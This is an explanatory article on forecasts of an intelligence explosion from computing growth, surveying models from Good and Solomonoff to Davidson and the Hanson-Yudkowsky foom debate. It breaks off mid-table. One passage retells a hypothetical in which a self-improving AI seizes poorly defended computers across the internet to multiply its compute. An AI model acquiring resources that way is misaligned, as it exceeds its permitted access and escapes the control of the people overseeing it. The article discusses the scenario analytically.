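# Forecasts of an intelligence explosion from scaling computing power, and the models behind them

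## What is an intelligence explosion, and what does scaling have to do with it?

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, in which years of advances arrive within months or less. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The idea remained a thought experiment for decades, but people now try to forecast it because companies have found that they can make AI more capable by using more computing power, and because AI does a growing part of the research used to develop new AI.

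Writers disagree about how fast growth must be to count as an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, require only that years of progress shrink to months, and concede that a precise test is still missing. Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. This would happen if the first doubling of capability took a year and each later one took three quarters as long as the one before, because infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. If the doublings instead took 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3, and so on, growth would still outpace any exponential, but the total time would increase without limit, so capability would never become infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord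 (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that forecasters have neglected this second kind of growth, and that infinite capability in finite time is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. Physical chips run at finite speed, so no real process can reach infinity, but a hundredfold speed-up that later levels off would be enough to matter.

Faster progress in AI would probably speed up other fields too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI able to replace human research labour will compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. This is a separate prediction from faster progress in AI itself, because laboratories and factories may not speed up as much as software.

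### The basic terms

The mechanism behind an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, gave the term its present meaning in 2001. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), his definition requires a system to get better at improving, not just better at some task. A chess program that trains itself into a stronger player doesn't qualify, because it has only become better at chess. A language model that writes faster training code for its successor does, because it has improved the process that produces successors, and such gains can compound. The word "self" is used loosely, and Ord counts both AI that edits its own files and AI that builds an entirely new system. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Favaro and Clark of the AI company Anthropic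 use the term much more narrowly, only for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), does nearly all intellectual work as well as people. It could do the desk work of an accountant, a programmer and a patent lawyer. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would be as far ahead of leading physicists in physics as chess programs are ahead of grandmasters in chess. People define AGI differently, so two forecasts of it may be about different things. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, for example, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is part of the way to superintelligence.

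A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as "human-level AI by 2035." Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and it is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes. A takeoff forecast might be "eighteen months from human-level AI to superintelligence." The labels for takeoff speeds also vary. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* describes a transition of years or decades as soft, while Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades to centuries and fast if it takes minutes to days.

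Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running AI. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are basic arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Scaling means improving AI by increasing compute, model size and data, without changing the basic method. For example, Meta used much the same method to build Llama 3.1 models of several sizes.

Better methods also let developers do more with the compute they have, and effective compute captures this by multiplying the two:

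effective compute = gain in efficiency × training compute

If a new algorithm reaches the old level of performance with half the compute, effective compute has doubled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which does substantially better than the earlier GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute. The essay, which presents a personal view and not that of Epoch AI as a whole, gives a guess of about 10 times a year for such software progress, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in training compute, that would make effective compute grow about 50 times a year, with a range from 10 to 250.

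The multiplication is a simplification, because some improvements save more compute at larger scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older network design with the modern transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at a very small scale and by a factor of 26 with thirty times as much compute. Some of the gains credited to better software may therefore come from scaling.

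### Four links from compute to explosion

The modern argument runs as a chain:

1. The compute available for AI grows.
2. AI becomes more capable as its compute grows.
3. At some level of capability, AI can do AI research.
4. That research produces more capable AI, which does more and better research.

The growth of compute is the best documented part. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Developers used more chips, better hardware and longer training runs, and most of the growth came from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen only about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Growth that depends on spending can slow when spending does, and there are some signs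 of that across the industry. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The leading companies are still growing faster than the rest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites forecasts that imply about fourfold growth in 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers a fairly clean test of the link between compute and capability. It compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. When both were plotted on logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly a straight line, which was about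 the same for both families. These are older models, though, and compute is not the only thing that raises capability. The Epoch AI essay on software progress describes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

AI has already taken over parts of AI research. *When AI builds itself* reports that people at Anthropic first wrote code themselves, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had coding agents write entire files. Chan and colleagues report that AI was writing over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026. Code is only part of research, and the figure is lower on a stricter measure. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues also estimate that AI will be able to complete projects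 of several months by mid-2028 if METR's recent trend continues, with time horizons doubling about every three months.

Once AI can do the research, companies can add researchers by adding computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while frontier companies employ thousands. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. They divide the first number by the second to get their estimate. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's AI, which is far from certain. A workforce of that size would also be of limited use if its members duplicated each other's work or waited for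 the same chips to run experiments.

A forecaster can get a date from this chain without considering feedback. The usual method is to estimate how much effective compute human-level AI needs, then extend the growth trend to see when it reaches that amount. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which based its estimates of the requirement on the human brain and other biological comparisons, originally gave a median date of around 2050. Scott Alexander, a blogger close to this debate, has argued that this may be more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

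The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how fast AI would advance. Tom Davidson's best guess in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) is that human-level AI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. Effective compute would grow that much in four years if it increased tenfold a year, or in a little over two years if it increased fiftyfold. Scaling alone could therefore produce quite an abrupt transition, and Davidson then adds the work that AI does along the way. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives the result as about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

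### The scale claim and the feedback claim

This chain contains two predictions that need separate evidence, though people often present them as one. The scale claim is that compute will keep growing, that capability will grow with it, and that enough scale will therefore produce human-level AI able to do AI research. The feedback claim is that this AI would then improve itself explosively.

Someone can easily accept the scale claim without expecting an intelligence explosion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models progress as so closely tied to compute that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. The paper acknowledges that this rules out an explosion from software alone. If so, AI could reach human level and then keep improving only as fast as the supply of chips allowed. Diminishing returns could also prevent an explosion. If each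 discovery requires more research than the one before, and that requirement grows faster than the automated workforce, progress fades even with AI doing all the work. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that AI may get better at improving AI for a few generations without any lasting acceleration, so early successes would not settle whether an explosion will follow.

The feedback claim could also hold even if the scale claim fails. Scaling might stall short of human level, perhaps for lack of data, and researchers might then find a new method that gets there with little extra compute. Feedback also doesn't require AI that can do everything. A system that was excellent at programming and experiments but hopeless at law could be enough to start it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately minimal model, in which self-amplification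 begins at a stability boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence. As in a nuclear chain reaction, what matters is whether each round of improvement sets off another at least as large. This depends on how a gain in AI's research ability changes the productivity of later development, which the paper says existing evaluations do not yet identify.

Timelines and takeoff speeds can also vary independently. One forecaster may expect human-level AI in 2028 followed by decades of gradual improvement, because experiments and construction limit the pace. Another may expect human-level AI no earlier than 2060 but superintelligence within a week of it, because by then there will be many fast chips on which to run the right program. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, combines a short timeline with a fast takeoff, with milestones from a superhuman coder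 to superintelligence falling within months of each other in 2027. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the four combinations of short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoffs, and preferred a short timeline with a slow takeoff.

"Slow" is a misleading word for what many of these people mean. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* discusses a definition by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth that fast would be extraordinary by historical standards. Slow takeoff might even bring superintelligence sooner, since AI that is useful earlier can start helping with AI research earlier. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* blames the label for years of people talking past each other, and proposes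 "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

### Software, chip design and chip production

Feedback could run through software, chip design or chip production. In the software route, AI finds better algorithms, produces better training data and writes better code, while the stock of chips stays roughly the same. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that many AIs could improve together by dividing the work and specialising. In chip design, AI designs faster processors and then runs on them. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the field, worked out an early version in 1985, in which each faster processor shortens the time needed to develop the next. In chip production, AI and robots make more chips and build more chip factories and data centres.

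The software route could be the fastest because it has the shortest feedback loop. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put improved AI back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips require manufacturing and construction that typically take years. A gigawatt-scale data centre alone takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Software has also improved faster in the past, doubling training efficiency about every 4.5 months, while AI chips have taken 1.7 years to double their performance per dollar. The length of the loop matters because, as Ord shows, growth cannot approach a vertical asymptote unless the time from one generation to the next falls rapidly towards zero.

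Improving software also takes time. A large training run can take three months or more, although developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Experiments also need chips, and a software intelligence explosion might run short of them because the stock of chips would be roughly fixed. Improving chip design and production would take longer than improving software, but it would relieve that shortage.

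This kind of feedback is not new. Better chips have powered better chip-design tools for decades without leading to an intelligence explosion. People did much of the work in that loop, and new chips did not bring more and faster engineers. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to differ because AI would take over a growing share of the work, up to all of it.

### LessWrong and the main models

Much of the modern modelling developed on and around LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009 with posts from Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson had led since 2006. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* traces some of the first users to an older mailing list, SL4. Activity declined in 2015 and 2016, and a team led by Oliver Habryka relaunched the site in 2017, according to *A Brief History of LessWrong*.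 The team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021, according to the EA Forum, and also runs the AI Alignment Forum for technical work. Yudkowsky had already co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under another name, in 2000. Its offshoot, the Center for Applied Rationality, holds workshops on clear thinking.

The main models start from quite different inputs, and only some of them yield a date.

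| Model | Year | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's speed explosion | 1985 | Doubling time of computer speed, with AI as the designer | Speed |
| Christiano's economic takeoff | 2018 | Growth of world output as AI improves | Speed |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Compute needed for human-level AI; growth of effective compute | Date: median originally about 2050 |
| Davidson's compute-centric model | 2023 | Effective compute for human-level AI; gap from 20% automation | Date and speed: about three years from 20% to full automation |
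| METR's time-horizon trend | 2025 | Length of task that AI completes half the time | Date: months-long projects by mid-2028, as Chan and colleagues extrapolate it |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Trends in coding ability; speed-up of research at each milestone | Date and speed: superintelligence within months of a superhuman coder |
| Chan and colleagues' feedback model | 2026 | Returns to research effort (progress accelerates if above 1); current pace of software progress | Speed: tenfold faster progress within about 1.5 years of full automation |
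| Ord's generation model | 2026 | Improvement per generation; time between generations | Speed |

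## How did early forecasters turn faster computers into a date?

The first people to predict when human-level AI would arrive had no trend in AI capability to extend, so they worked from the speed and price of computers. Most estimated how much computing the brain does, calculated when computers would match it, and expected human-level AI around then or somewhat later. Several then added a feedback step, in which the machines design their own successors.

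### Good's lizard and the baby Newton

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that a good enough machine could start designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He gave a date for this explosion in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962).

Good's 1962 argument was that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about the last million went into the human form, so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who could do that could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense. A small percentage more would pay for "the baby Newton and better". People would then educate the machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good's guess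 for when all this would happen was 1978.

The move from lizard to baby is an early scaling argument. It assumes that a lizard is limited by its small brain, so more components should make up the difference. Good based his cost estimate on the human cortex, with about 10 billion neurons and perhaps a hundred input branches on each. He added that his estimate might be too high, because electronic parts would run about a million times faster than neurons.

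Good also considered why machines might fail to produce an intelligence explosion. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. If it did, the best hope of an explosion would be specially bred human geniuses. Very large brains might also be impossible to organise. That would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are, though Good preferred the explanation that a bigger head would make them top-heavy.

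Good's better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century and that it would set off an intelligence explosion. He offered this as an opinion, without a calculation.

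The 1965 paper also includes a guess about cost, which came out of an argument with B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He did not derive the factor of two. His estimate, like the cheap step from baby to baby Newton, assumes that intelligence rises steeply with spending once the basic design works.

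### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote the feedback down as equations. He first set out a series of milestones, starting from the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched the field:

- **A:** the Dartmouth meeting itself
- **B:** a general theory of problem solving
- **C:** a machine that can usefully work on improving itself
- **D:** a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads
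- **E:** a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science
- **F:** a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community
- **G:** a machine with many times that capacity

He saw the general theory as the bottleneck and thought it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. Self-improvement and reading might follow within five or ten years, and the human-level machine a few years after that.

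He was more exact about the hardware. He guessed that a machine with the computing power of a brain would cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand of them, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. Computing costs were halving about every four years, so over forty years they would fall a thousandfold, bringing the price down to $100 million in about 2025.

His equations take over from there. Let *c* be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with today's human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then:

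dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

According to the first equation, money buys artificial researchers, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of size 1 doubles computing per dollar every four years and a community of size 2 does it in two. Combining the equations gives:

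dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term produces the explosion. Once *c* is large, a community twice the size grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and *c* reaches infinity at a finite date. If spending is $10 million a year and the price is $100 million, R is 0.1 and *c* reaches infinity after about 11 years, or around 2036. Changing the spending has surprisingly little effect on the date. Spending ten times as much shortens the time to 4.6 years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to 21.5 years.

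Solomonoff forecast growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, enough to fit a century of science into a single year, rather than the infinity his equations gave. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. He thought his would break down because they assumed the cost of computing would keep falling, and past declines had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

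He added as an afterthought that a brain-equivalent machine might cost 3 to 10 times more than he had assumed, but that the machine needed to match the whole community might be smaller by at least the same factor, because the parts of one large machine would communicate better than people do. The bigger risk to the forecast is probably the second equation, which assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, even after they have made many of the easier discoveries.

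### Counting the brain's operations

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its lasting name, "singularity". In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he used the word for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing ways of predicting the future would fail. Replying to critics in 1998, he said he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

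Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years because computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He did not estimate the brain's computing power himself, but he described a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines, where most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, and the singularity might never come.

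The ten-to-forty-year estimate was the work of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, explained how he measured the brain. He started with the retina, because its job is well understood and robot vision programs do something similar:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second.
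2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec then extended the downward trend in computing prices and projected that a machine of that power would cost about $1,000 before 2030. He cared about cheap machines because he doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person.

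He checked his figure for the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For chess, Deep Blue's computing power was equivalent to about one thirtieth of that figure, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. The check is weak because he gave no independent measurement of that efficiency.

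Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold between the 1970s and 1998. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and computers and got 10¹² operations a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and got 10¹³. For the 1998 figure he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Yet his date for an affordable machine hardly moved after the 1980s, because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected. On an exponential trend, a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by only a few years.

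In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) gave a range for the computing power needed to match a human brain. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second as the low end. For the high end, he assumed every neuron would be simulated separately and multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get roughly 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer in 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access.

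Bostrom treated software as a separate problem and expected neuroscience to solve it. His "wild guess" was that in about fifteen years people would understand the brain's learning principles well enough to copy them. He thought they might need to know fairly little, because much of the brain's cortex seems to organise itself through experience. He was less hopeful about backpropagation, a method of training artificial neural networks that developers now use for large language models, because he thought it scaled badly.

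The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected hardware that powerful to cost about $1,000 by around 2020. He allowed roughly another decade for the software, which he expected to come from studying the brain in detail, and so forecast human-level AI by 2029. He then extended the price trend to reach a date of 2045 for the singularity. By then, he calculated, a year's spending of about $1 trillion would buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains. He kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

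Kurzweil's model is milder than Solomonoff's because knowledge stays finite at every date. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he noted that if knowledge grows at a rate proportional to any power of itself above 1, it becomes infinite at a finite time. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite resources, and thought the trends fitted a double exponential instead, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

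### Yudkowsky's halving series

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity" has the simplest version of the feedback argument. Human engineers double the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose that AI as capable as those engineers takes over their work. It needs two years for the first doubling. It then runs twice as fast, so it does the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year, and the one after that in six months. In months, the intervals add up to:

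24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 ÷ (1 − ½) = 48

Computing power therefore becomes infinite four years after AI reaches human level. The series gives only this interval, so the starting date has to come from a hardware forecast. The version quoted in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (Hanson, 1998) puts human-equivalent computers at around 2035. Another version, on Laurel Papworth's blog, gives 2021.

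The argument depends on several assumptions:

- AI does all the research, and a computer that is twice as fast does twice as much of it.
- Every doubling takes the same amount of work, so the problems never get harder.
- Factories and experiments speed up as much as thinking does.
- Computers have no physical limit.

Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference. If each doubling took 50% more work than the one before, each interval would be three quarters as long as the last, and the total would be 96 months instead of 48. If each took twice as much work, every interval would stay at 24 months and there would be no acceleration. Manufacturing is an even harder constraint. The tenth doubling in the original series takes about a day and a half, in which a new chip would have to be designed, produced and installed. If production took three months however fast the AI ran, no interval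 could be shorter than that, and computing power would grow exponentially but never become infinite.

People on the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky discussed the idea, objected at once. Hanson (1996) replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why it should double every two subjective years. Eugene Leitl (1996) denied that computing power was still doubling every two years, partly because memory was hardly getting faster. In 1998, Hanson wrote that he did not think chip progress had sped up in proportion to the number of people working on it, though he had no figures, and he doubted that doubling their number would double the pace. Damien Sullivan (1998) pointed out that engineers already used each generation of computers to design the next. The historical doubling time therefore included some of the feedback that Yudkowsky was adding.

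Yudkowsky answered the same day that the series illustrated positive feedback and was not a plausible scenario. He conceded that nothing justified assuming that the doubling time, which he now put at eighteen months, would hold forever, or that AI would have exactly human abilities. He also thought the series left out the strongest effects, above all AI that becomes more intelligent, not just faster. His own, bolder forecast was that with computing power equal to a brain and an effort like the Manhattan Project, he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years, and the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He gave little support for those numbers. Hanson replied that the series was the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages.

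Yudkowsky later moved closer to his critics on one point. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers in 2008 received computers from 2018, and he rejected the idea that chips would then improve ten times faster. He has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

### Would the software follow the hardware?

All of these forecasts base their dates on hardware, except the halving series, which starts from human-level AI. They differ more on where the software will come from.

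| Forecast | Brain-equivalent hardware | Where the software comes from | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Cost estimated from 10 billion neurons | A brain-like machine that learns as a baby does | 1978 |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | $10 million in 1985, then halving every four years | A general theory, probably within 2 to 25 years | About 2036 for the infinity point |
| Vinge, 1993 | About 2002 to 2032, on the workshop's majority view | Trial and error | 2005 to 2030 |
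| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 before 2030 | Programs that learn from examples | Humanlike robots before 2050 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 2004 to 2024 | Neuroscience, in about 15 years | By about 2033 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 by about 2020 | Detailed study of the brain | 2029 for human level, 2045 for the singularity |

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, disagreed. According to Moravec, McCarthy thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. If so, nobody could use a chart of computer prices to date human-level AI, because the timing of such breakthroughs can't be extrapolated. Many other AI researchers expected human-level machines to take centuries, given the field's slow progress.

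Moravec replied that AI had never had a fair test. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had less and less money for each machine, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions a second, roughly insect level on his scale. It then rose to 500 million by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. Bostrom used the same history to argue that the stagnation of the 1970s and 1980s was weak evidence about the future.

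Moravec also had a reason to expect software to improve as computers got faster. Early programs for reading printed text relied on rules that people wrote by hand. As computers passed 100 million instructions a second, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, so more computing power replaced some of the programmer's work. He expected developers to train robot software on machines perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones that would run it, so a computer equal to one brain would not be enough to create the software. His examples support a link between computing power and particular skills, but they are much weaker evidence that general intelligence would arrive once computers matched the power of a human brain, a level well beyond anything he could test.

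Vinge was the most cautious about software. In his 1993 essay he expected many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. In his 1998 replies he described a way the whole forecast could fail, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this conjecture, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of computing power adds the same amount, and exponential progress in chips produces only steady progress in what computers can do. He watched for signs of this in the failure of large software projects. In a 2005 talk he warned against trusting any trend extrapolation and presented the singularity as one of four scenarios, though the most likely of those that were not disasters.

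Bostrom's later postscripts provide an early test of the assumption. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This was a weak test, because one supercomputer is far from the cheap and plentiful machines that Moravec thought researchers would need. In 2008, Bostrom added that he had only set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability of that below 50%.

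## Would one AI pull ahead within days, or would growth speed up across the whole economy?

Solomonoff and Kurzweil forecast the growth of computing and knowledge for the world as a whole, which left open who would own the gains. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated that question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. People on LessWrong call such an event "foom", after the sound of something expanding very fast.

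### A chain reaction inside one machine

Yudkowsky starts by distinguishing a search process from the things it finds. Natural selection produced cats and beavers without becoming much better at selecting. People produced science and technology with brains that have hardly changed since farming began. Progress sped up in both cases because earlier discoveries made later ones easier, but the search process stayed roughly the same. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would improve the search process too.

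Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* uses a bond to show how reinvestment changes growth. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings rise in a straight line (y = mt), but if the owner buys more bonds with it, wealth grows exponentially (dy/dt = my). Technology already grows roughly exponentially with unimproved human brains doing the research, so Yudkowsky expected a steeper curve once research also improved the researchers. He gave the example of dy/dt = eʸ, which reaches infinity at t = 1 when it starts from y = 0, but he didn't predict that exact form. He also thought the process might peter out if improvements failed to produce further improvements. He considered a smooth, gradual rise unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

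A reader objected that *m* in the bond equation can take any value, so the equation describes slow growth as well as fast. This criticism is fair for the exponential case, since an AI that improved itself by 3% a year would be growing exponentially but too slowly to be called an explosion. Yudkowsky doubted that any mathematics could predict the path of a takeoff, and made only the qualitative claim that it would be either very slow or very fast by human standards.

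His best-known analogy, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, is the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The reaction's growth depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission set off. Fermi calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place and the control rods far enough out, *k* reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. If *k* had been 0.9994, the intensity would have levelled off. One more layer of the same material made the difference, and extending the graph of earlier readings would not have predicted it.

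The delay between rounds matters too, as Yudkowsky explained in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). About 0.6% of the neutrons from a fission come out late, and Fermi's reactor needed these late neutrons to keep going. Had *k* been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky compared this faster reaction to an AI that improves its own software or buys time on more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

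Yudkowsky acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, because each fission is like the last, whereas a self-improving AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to keep finding new ones. Readers also pointed out at the time that Fermi could calculate *k* from a physical theory, and Yudkowsky had no such theory for AI. The reactor is evidence that a small change can tip a process into runaway growth, but not that AI research has such a tipping point or is near one.

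Extra hardware could push an AI over such a point. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a great many, and ends up with 10,000 times the computing power. If its methods are crude, this might make it only ten times faster at finding improvements. But each improvement would now apply to 10,000 times as much hardware, and so lead to more improvements. By comparison, the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold.

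Hanson summarised the scenario as sixty doublings of capability in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind some years to reach the critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before the AI could build molecular machines, and further growth after that. He added that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. Whether it happens within days is therefore a poor test of his view, which depends more on one project leaving everyone else behind.

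### Thousands of small insights

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that plans to secretly use a set of tools to improve those same tools until it can dominate most industries. He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start with some of the most useful tools of the century, yet it didn't become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

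Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If AI is similar, no single project can pull ahead on its own ideas, because most of the ideas it needs will come from other people. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting", because a mouse helps its designer work but doesn't improve the designer's brain.

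A leader's information also leaks to its competitors. According to Hanson, the best competitor gets further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less far ahead when competitors share standards, trade parts and copy each other. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, but farmers and industrialists had much less of a winner-takes-all advantage, mainly because copying had become easier, Hanson argued. He expected this trend to continue.

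None of this made him expect slow growth. In Hanson (1998), *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, the main finding is that two million years of world output fit a series of exponential modes, each about a hundred times faster than its predecessor. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the doubling times from a later version of the paper:

| Growth mode | Began, roughly | Time for world output to double |
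|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million years ago | 224,000 years |
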